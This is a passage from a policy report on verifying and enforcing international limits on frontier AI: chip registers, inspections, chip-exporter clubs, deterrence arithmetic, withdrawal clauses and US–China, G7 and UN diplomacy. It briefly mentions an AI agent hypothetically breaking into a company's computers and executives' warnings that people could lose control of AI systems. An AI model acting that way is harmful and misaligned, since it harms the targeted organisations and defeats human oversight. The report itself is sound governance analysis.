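| Inspection of data centres | Chips, power use and the probable type of work | Equipment, and research if inspectors see records | Deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term if the operator may be deceptive |
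| Devices on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Potentially little more than a total | Requires research and development |
| Intelligence gathering | Possible undeclared sites | The accuser's sources, if it shares its evidence | Coarse detection through power use is deployable |
| Interviews with staff | What people and AI systems actually did | Potentially any secret the person knows | Needs no new hardware, but does need legal protection |

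Declarations are the easiest place to start. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company records every use of its chips, sorts the work into categories and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not class as capabilities research, so that outsiders can judge whether it labeled them honestly. An auditor checks the records behind the report. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version could withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but they argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

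Cloud companies can confirm part of a declaration without reading the customer's code, because they already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. But their records cover only their own data centres, and the largest developers also own chips. A false declaration can itself be a breach of the agreement, so discovering one is useful to an inspector even if nobody can reconstruct what the chips were doing.

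**A chip register** would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and record later sales. It is feasible because so few companies make these chips. Ansari warns that this concentration will not last indefinitely, so a register started in ten years might miss many of the chips that matter. Even a complete register would show only what a country could do, because it would not record whether ten thousand chips were training a new model or answering questions for a hospital.

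Since developers rent chips as well as buy them, the register would also need to identify large cloud customers. A 2023 American executive order required cloud companies to verify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Identity checks are simple for one company, but they become harder and more commercially sensitive when several companies in different countries have to combine their records to see a customer's total computing use.

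Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips, examine how operators have connected them and compare the electricity bill with the declared work. A training run uses a lot of power continuously. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, averaged 150 kilowatts during training, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But a climate simulation can look similar on an electricity meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

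Software that combines power with other signals does better. In one set of experiments it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. If inspectors applied it to 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of them undeclared training runs, and it was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs. Only 28% of the alarms would be real. Inspectors can use the software to decide where to look, but a government should not accuse a rival based on one alarm. No one has systematically tested the software's accuracy against an operator who is trying to mislead it.

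Inspectors checking a limit on AI research need to see far more than power use, and companies will resist making the results public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

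This arrangement lets the public know that an independent group saw the evidence, but not whether the group interpreted it correctly. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. China would probably not accept such a report from an American evaluator about an American company. An international body might need inspectors from both countries to see the full evidence under strict secrecy rules, which is the access companies will be most reluctant to grant.

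Devices on chips could reduce that problem by reporting a number, so the company would not have to open its records. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to provide evidence that a suspicious foreign government would accept. A second design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip so that the chip stops working without a valid licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A third design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This processor is easier to protect, but nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down.

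None of these is ready for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the devices. If work began in January 2027, coverage would become wide between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments may also fear that a foreign device on their chips could spy on them or switch the chips off. Ansari thinks the devices only need to make tampering evident, not impossible, which is more realistic and similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use for their seals.

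**Intelligence gathering** is the only method here that doesn't need the other side's permission. Infrared images can reveal the heat from a large undeclared data centre, and electricity use can help confirm the finding. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking their arms agreements from a distance. An AI treaty could include the same promise. However, infrared images don't show what the chips are computing, and as training becomes more efficient, the data centres that need monitoring will be smaller and harder to identify. A spy or an intercepted message may provide better evidence, but a government will hesitate to share it. Other governments have good reason to ask to see that evidence, because the United States and Britain made false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

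**Interviews** can reveal what meters can't measure, such as whether a person or an AI system chose last month's experiments. Inspectors could speak to engineers separately and compare their accounts with the company's records. Employees would need the right to speak without a manager present and protection from dismissal or prosecution for doing so. Those guarantees are less reliable in a country without independent courts. When UN inspectors wanted to question Iraqi scientists in 2002 and 2003, many refused to talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room. Chinese engineers might be similarly reluctant to speak privately, and so might American engineers who own several million dollars of shares in their company.

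## Giving states reasons to join, comply and stay

A government that accepts limits on frontier AI gives up some freedom before it knows whether others will keep their word, so it will want something in return. Ho and colleagues listed this among the main difficulties for a standard-setting body. Most proposed solutions are conditional-access clubs, groups of states that give members access to chips, models or markets in return for following the rules and deny that access to other states.

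### What members could gain

Advanced chips are the most tangible reward. Few companies make them, customs officers can stop them at a border, and a country that wants its own AI industry has to keep buying them. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" put close allies in one group with almost no restrictions on buying chips, countries under an American arms embargo in another, and the rest of the world in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The rule had ranked countries mainly by their relations with Washington, so a government in the middle group could not reach the top by regulating its AI developers well.

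Access to models is easier to give, because a developer can serve foreign customers from its own data centres and cut them off later. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. It also supported building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. A government that accepts such an offer remains a customer and can lose service quickly, as the withdrawal order of June 2026 showed.

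Shared benefits, such as money, training, and computing time for hospitals and universities, matter most to countries without frontier developers. Those countries give up little by accepting limits on training frontier models, so fairly modest benefits might persuade them.

Clubs can also put non-members at a disadvantage. Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, may not trade the chemicals it controls with non-members, and every UN member state eventually joined. But manufacturers found affordable substitutes for most of those chemicals, and frontier AI has no such substitute.

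Chips and aid would offer little to the United States, which already has the chips, the models and the most frontier developers. Its main reason to join would be reassurance that China was holding back too. China would want the same reassurance about American companies, and probably chips as well. A club could therefore recruit dozens of members with chips and aid and still have little to offer the United States, unless its inspectors were good enough to verify that China was holding back.

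### Chips in return for regulation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another, starting with national regulation above a compute threshold. A developer would have to tell its government about a large training run in advance and might later need approval for it. It would also have to protect the model from theft, let auditors see how data centres were using their chips, and have the model independently tested before release.

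An International AI Agency would then write common standards for these national systems and check that the systems meet them. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as guard against its dangers. Belfield expects it to consist of American allies, without China.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give governments a reason to follow the agency's standards. It is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Chip-exporting countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had found satisfactory. A country that failed could improve its rules and regain access. Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages: a chip register, which could begin with reports from six companies,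 then audits of who had held each chip, then security features on the chips. Exporters would withhold chips from non-members only in the last stage.

The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, where partners that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. He rates it as more legitimate and safer than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. A share in a frontier model would be a strong reason to join for a country that could never afford one alone.

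Belfield assumes that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together control the chip supply. He also assumes that buyers cannot stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, and that China is "years if not decades away" from supplying itself.

The claim about stockpiles is only partly right, because a country that stops receiving new chips will fall behind the frontier but can still reach a fixed level of capability with the chips it has. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, 19,000 H100s can do after two years what would have taken about 680,000 at the start. Withholding chips is therefore a better way to stop a country from leading than to stop it from ever building a model that today's governments would consider dangerous. Belfield acknowledges that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case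 for all four institutions.

### Adding shared benefits

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a broader reward. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and withholding those capabilities would prevent non-members from undercutting members. The title refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power.

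Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the scheme from the start, partly because many governments think earlier nuclear programmes promised more help than they delivered. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions.

A central organisation would write the standards, and members would put them into national law. Its experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier hardware and software.

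If the club gives a country chips and a copy of a model, that country can leave and keep both. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that are useful to recipients but that they cannot keep if they defect. Access to a model in another member's data centre meets the second condition because the host can end it, but this also means it does less to make the recipient independent.

O'Keefe's plan relies on the United States and its allies controlling the supply chain, where they contributed more than 90% of the value in 2024. He concedes that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and remained outside. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join. The plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that regards its leading AI company as a military asset may regulate it less strictly.

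### Certifying countries rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on access to markets. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulation. It would check whether a jurisdiction had adopted the common standards and could enforce them, while national regulators dealt with the companies. This would keep foreign inspectors further from American or Chinese trade secrets.

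Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if their government does not meet ICAO standards. Airlines that want to fly there therefore have a reason to want their government to meet those standards.

For AI, members would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also withhold chips and other inputs. In one version of the standard, countries would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but the national government would still impose any penalties.

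Agreements often fail because punishing a violator is a burden that each member hopes another will take on. Trager and colleagues would certify a country only if it restricted trade with violators. A country that kept trading freely with a violator would then risk its own access to the other members' markets. Members would punish violators by default, and governments that wanted to avoid doing so would have to coordinate. But if one of the largest markets left, the others might relax their restrictions to keep trading with it, and Trager and colleagues recognise that the agreement might not survive.

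Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import rule to AI. They can identify an aircraft's country of registration, but not which model helped to design a car or wrote part of its software. A ban on buying AI services directly from uncertified countries would be easier to apply, and probably a better place to start.

| Design | Who has to meet the standard | Main reward | What it assumes about chips |
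|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Countries that import advanced chips | Chips, and for allies a share in a joint project | Five exporters cooperate for years, and China cannot replace them |
| O'Keefe | Member governments | Chips, models and aid | Allies keep control of the supply, or China joins |
| Trager and colleagues | Any jurisdiction that wants to sell AI to members | Access to markets | Chip controls help but are not essential |

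The United States would be an awkward member of all three. It has no federal licensing system like the one Trager and colleagues describe, and CAISI's tests are voluntary. It also gets most of its advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, so under a strict reading of Belfield's agreement it would need certification to import them. Taiwan is unlikely to refuse to export the chips, since it depends on American military support. Unless the United States regulated its own developers first, the rule would in practice apply only to countries with less power.

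### How much control over chips is left

Chinese factories already make AI chips, but apparently not enough of them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He also warned that China was catching up quickly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the lithography machine that only ASML sells. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

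These reports are about a year old, and Chinese output has probably grown since. They still suggest that Belfield was right about "years" but should not have counted on decades. He expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. If China can supply itself with chips by the early 2030s, the exporters may lose much of their influence before the agreement is ready and before most of the world's chips have security devices. A designer who wants to use chips as an incentive should offer them early.

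The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is indirect evidence that Chinese companies still want American chips, since the US would have little reason to block a service they didn't need. In May, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the data centre was. But these controls applied to buyers, so Chinese developers could still rent chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need a licence if a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

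The US rule addresses a gap in Belfield's design, which relies on controlling chip imports. But it bases access on a company's nationality, so no Chinese developer can earn access by accepting safety tests. Belfield's agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. As long as the United States withholds chips to stay ahead, it cannot easily offer them as a reward for slowing down.

The rule also affects partners of the United States. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for certain American-owned customers. Singapore has joined Pax Silica and helps lead the AI safety institutes' joint tests, yet its own companies now need a licence for chips that an American company in Singapore may be able to get without one. If cooperation does not secure a supply of chips, other governments have less reason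 to cooperate.

American policy has also changed direction within a year, and a club needs a supply policy that members can predict for longer than that. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them, according to Baker McKenzie. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include restrictions concerning military users and remote access, and a limit on total computing power of half the amount shipped to American customers. None of the listed conditions depends on how China regulates frontier AI. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, instead of the usual office. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow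 at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

China can also refuse the chips offered as a reward. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It is hard to influence a government by offering better chips if it is willing to accept weaker ones to build its own industry.

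### When cheating pays

Suppose a member is considering a secret training run above the agreed limit. Let p be the chance that others detect it, P the penalty if they do, L the benefits of membership that the state should expect to lose, and G its gain from cheating. The state complies if:

pP + L > G

If the club withdraws benefits worth B only from states it catches, L equals pB, and the condition becomes p(P + B) > G.

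For example, the run might bring the state $30 billion in extra business. If others catch it, tariffs will cost it $50 billion, and it will lose chips and model access worth $60 billion. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20 billion and the expected loss of benefits is $24 billion. The total of $44 billion exceeds the gain, so the state complies. It would cheat if the chance of detection fell below about 27% (30 divided by 110).

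Now suppose that the first country to build superintelligence will gain $10 trillion, and that the secret run raises a country's chance of being first by five percentage points. The expected gain from cheating is then $500 billion. The country loses only $110 billion even if others are certain to find out afterwards. If the chance of detection is 40%, the club would need to raise the penalty from $50 billion to $1,190 billion to deter cheating. That is more than twice the value of all the goods China sold to the United States in 2024. A country with superintelligence might also be too powerful for anyone to punish.

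Detection is a much stronger deterrent if it comes early enough to stop the run, because the state then also loses the gain from it. Its expected gain falls to (1 − p)G, and it complies if p(P + B) > (1 − p)G. In this example, that requires a detection chance of at least 82%.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial gain | 40% | $44 billion | $30 billion | Complies |
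| Ordinary gain, weaker monitoring | 20% | $22 billion | $30 billion | Cheats |
| Prize for being first | 40% | $44 billion | $500 billion | Cheats |
| Same prize, detection after the run | 100% | $110 billion | $500 billion | Cheats |
| Same prize, detection in time to stop the run | 90% | $99 billion | $50 billion | Complies |

These amounts are invented, and governments do not usually make such calculations explicitly. But the example shows why trade penalties that work for ordinary commercial violations could fail in a race to superintelligence. The club would need to spend more on finding violations early and have the right to halt a suspicious run while inspectors investigated.

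Another approach is to reduce the advantage of being first. If members had a reliable agreement to share the benefits, being first might be worth only $1 trillion more than being second. Raising the chance of being first by five percentage points would then be worth $50 billion, and a 46% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, even if detection came after the training run. This is a better argument for benefit-sharing than generosity alone, although it depends on the winner keeping its promise when nobody may be able to enforce it.

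The calculation also differs between members. Losing access to American chips would harm Singapore but not the United States, and few governments would be willing to impose $50 billion of tariffs on Washington. Fear of a rival also raises G. A government that suspects China or the United States of cheating will consider what it would lose by coming second, so when verification is poor, even states that would prefer to comply can be tempted to cheat.

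### What research on treaties has found

The broadest study of whether treaties work, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In a ten-year project, the researchers went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies measuring treaties' effects, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, he explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

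Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that some may have been harmful, and that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. The child labour finding needs particular caution, because a government that joins the convention may start counting child labour better.

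Hoffman and colleagues found that one design choice, an enforcement mechanism, might help treaties in the weaker areas. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend enforcement to policymakers. Effective treaties also seemed to work mainly by changing what governments considered normal, and less through slow legal processes, so an AI agreement might have some effect before any court or inspector acts.

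Trager and colleagues cite the study to support their trade restrictions, but it supports them less directly than they suggest. Most trade treaties succeed at increasing trade, which both sides usually want anyway. This does not show that adding an import ban to an AI safety treaty would make countries safer. The finding on enforcement is more relevant, since an import ban is a form of enforcement. But governments may agree to strong enforcement mostly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the enforcement may not be what makes those treaties work.

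The study cannot establish how well an AI treaty would work, because researchers have evaluated only a small part of the more than 250,000 existing treaties and countries do not join treaties at random. Some successes, such as nuclear wars prevented by arms control, are also nearly impossible to measure. The results are still a good reason to doubt an agreement enforced only through a regular conference.

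### Leaving the agreement

Governments are more willing to join a treaty if they can leave it, but an easy exit makes the treaty less reassuring to everyone else. Finke found that exit clauses in arms control and environmental agreements mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave. That state must usually give notice, and in several arms treaties it must also name "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The state decides for itself whether an event qualifies.

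The last column below shows how much training efficiency would improve during each notice period at a rate of sixfold a year.

| Agreement | Notice | What happened | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 | 1.6 times |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | | 1.8 times |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | 2.4 times |
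| Paris climate agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States left twice | 6 times |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 | 36 times |

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Members should be able to leave before the newcomer overtakes them, so the notice period should be no longer than that. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

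Omitting an exit clause seems unwise. International law normally does not let a state leave a treaty that lacks one, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake will probably stop complying anyway, and may do so in secret. An exit clause would let it withdraw openly, which would at least warn the other states.

For the states that remain, notice of withdrawal should be long enough to prepare a response. A country that already has its data centres could start training above the limit on the day it left. If the run took 90 days, four months' notice would give the others about seven months before the model was ready. The NPT's three months would give them six, and the ABM Treaty's six months would give them nine. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so two years' notice would be far too long. Few governments would wait that long if they thought a rival was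 about to overtake them. China, which is behind, would probably want a longer period than the United States.

A withdrawal notice period of four to six months is sensible, but only if inspectors stay until it ends. Otherwise a government could give notice, expel the inspectors and complete a 90-day training run before it was legally free to start one. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect, then argued in 2003 that it had only one day's notice left to give. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later. An AI agreement should therefore require a state that resumes a suspended withdrawal to give the full notice again.

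Finke would end the agreement after five years unless members accepted new conditions or extended it by two years. A fixed term lets governments join without committing forever, although they would have to keep lowering any compute limit until the agreement ended.

Withdrawal can also damage other agreements. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the nuclear arms reduction treaty START II. If an AI club links safety rules to chips, models and trade, one departure could affect all of them. Members should agree in advance on what a departing state may keep. They could stop new chip deliveries and access to frontier models on the day the state gives notice, while its obligations continue until the notice period ends. This would be harder to apply to the United States than to any other member, because American companies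 supply most of those chips and models.

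## Getting from a proposal to an agreement

A government that wants limits on frontier AI has five main ways to get other countries to agree to them. It can regulate its own developers and then recognise other countries' tests, negotiate directly with its main rival, start with a few willing states, go through the UN, or prepare a text and wait for a crisis to make it acceptable. Earlier agreements suggest roughly how long each route takes.

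| Route | Steps | Time in earlier cases | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law, then mutual recognition | Two countries regulate their developers, compare rules and accept each other's tests | EU AI Act: three years from proposal to law. US–EU recognition of drug-factory inspections: 19 years from signature to use | Deadlines slip, or the rules stay secret |
| US–China channel | Leaders agree to talk, officials define alerts, and limits follow | US–Soviet hotline: eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. First limits on nuclear missiles: nine years more | A serious incident goes unreported, or one side suspends talks over another dispute |
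| Small group that grows | A few states write standards, review one another and admit others | FATF, on money laundering: under a year to its first standards, 18 years until China joined | Signatures increase but duties do not |
| UN process | The General Assembly gives a mandate, states negotiate, then ratify | Chemical Weapons Convention: about 12 years of talks, then four more to take effect | The mandate runs out, or the main powers stay away |
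| Action after a crisis | Experts draft a text in advance, and governments adopt it after a disaster | Chernobyl: five months to a treaty on reporting accidents, eight years to one on reactor safety | A serious incident passes and produces only statements |

In these cases, governments agreed on warnings or common standards within a year, but they took eight years or more to agree on commitments that covered their own factories, power stations or weapons.

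### American rules first

Before two countries can recognise each other's safety tests, each has to know what the other tests for. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 makes that difficult. According to Tanner and colleagues, officials use a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government early access, but the framework states no purpose for this beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The order rules out compulsory licences. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while CAISI's parent agency only advises.

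In September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. A British or Japanese regulator would have a more practical objection, because it could not accept an American test in place of its own without knowing what the test involved.

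The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more open, since Trump published its two pages himself. Mascellino describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
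3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The first layer applies to training, so on paper it covers the internal systems that CAISI cannot demand to see. That makes it the most useful part of the accord for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. But the companies made these promises to a president who told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

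The administration has since added some structure. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and later met all six companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to apply.

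By February, outsiders should be able to check whether each company has named its auditor and whether the standards are public. If neither has happened, other governments will have nothing to recognise.

The companies and the president agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also introduced in September 2025, would instead let AI companies apply for waivers from federal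 rules.

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier bipartisan bill, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models, lapsed in January 2025, about two weeks after its sponsors introduced it.

The EU is further along because its duties for general-purpose models are already law, although in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. American companies that want to sell in Europe have to follow European rules whatever the US government decides. That gives them a reason to want the two systems to match, which is probably the strongest force behind this route.

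### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected specialists' views on the new channels and said it was uncertain how much they would achieve. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

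The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held that conversation on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. According to Curi, they discussed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to pose a national security risk. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the Chinese side called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which in diplomatic language means the meeting went reasonably well.

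Trump and Xi approved the incident channel at their summit in Washington a few days later. Wu reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces and extended their trade truce by two months. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups.

Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Without a threshold for what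 counts as serious, an American official could learn that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese company's computers and conclude in good faith that the incident was too small to report.

The clearest result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was a pledge on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's summary that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The pledge is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But "major" is vague, and neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

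Bessent also said that competition in AI would not affect the military agreement, and that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He may be right that the agreement is compatible with competition, because a general promise to keep people involved requires little of either side today. A limit on frontier development would be harder to reconcile with competition, because it would directly affect who is ahead.

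Fudan University points out that the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, whereas diplomats and technology officials shaped the first round under Biden. Trade negotiators meet often and can get their leaders' attention. They also bargain over tariffs, minerals and chips, so a dispute about any of these could interrupt the AI talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel should keep working during such a dispute, and the simplest way to protect it is to have technical staff run it from a separate office.

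Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have put off decisions on the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce until then, so they will have less time to discuss AI. A published alert threshold would be a good sign, even if the leaders agreed on nothing else.

### The G7 and the companies' offer

The G7 could start a smaller group more quickly. When its leaders met at Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI to discuss regulation and infrastructure over lunch. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt also joined the summit's discussions.

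According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders adopted nine declarations. The one on protecting children online commits them to safety by design and to making their national rules compatible. They produced much less on frontier AI. In May, officials had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI developers, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

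The AI companies had offered to help create common standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in a Brookings article two weeks later that the G7 should accept the offer but make it enforceable. A company that has publicly offered to meet a standard will find it hard to justify objecting to a penalty for missing it. The penalty would have little effect on companies that keep their word, and it would protect them from rivals that make the same promise and ignore it.

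The G7 has no staff or legal powers of its own, so it cannot enforce a standard itself, but its members could in three ways. They could buy AI only from companies that meet the standard, and write the standard into their contracts. They could treat a company's broken public promise as deceptive advertising, which most of them already prohibit. Or they could pass laws, which would take longest but would also cover companies that had promised nothing.

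The main objection is that companies may offer less once their promises become enforceable. In the Paris declaration of November, for example, they accepted independent evaluation only where it was "appropriate and proportionate". A government could start by enforcing the few precise promises, such as reporting a serious incident within a fixed number of days, and leave the vague ones voluntary until evaluators know how to measure compliance.

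FATF shows what this route can achieve. G7 leaders created it in Paris in 1989 with 16 members, and it published 40 recommendations the following year. It began to name uncooperative countries in 2000, and China joined in 2007. But FATF's founders included the countries with the largest banks, which most needed regulating, whereas the leaders' call of September 2026 began without the United States or China.

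The timing is also awkward for the G7 because the United States will hold the group's presidency in 2027 and set its agenda. An administration that opposes global governance might still host talks on incident reporting among allies, particularly if American companies ask for them.

### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

Nearly 4,000 people registered or came to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres opened it with four priorities, as a transcript of the session, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, records:

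- Safety, including common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks
- Human rights, with people making the final decision in areas such as justice and health care
- Help for developing countries, through a fund and a network to which more than 20 states had already nominated centres
- Transparency about the energy, water and land that AI uses

He also announced a pledge on child safety and repeated his call for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. The fund, the network and the pledge give officials something to work on before the next session. His proposal for frontier baselines matters most for a coordination body, but it has no comparable project behind it.

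The United States sent a senior White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings discussion in which some participants thought the Dialogue was the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

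On 23 September, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council on the subject, according to BNN Bloomberg. Altman and Amodei warned that people might lose control of AI systems and that the systems could get into the wrong hands (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the executives as pleading with the UN to set controls on the technology they were designing.

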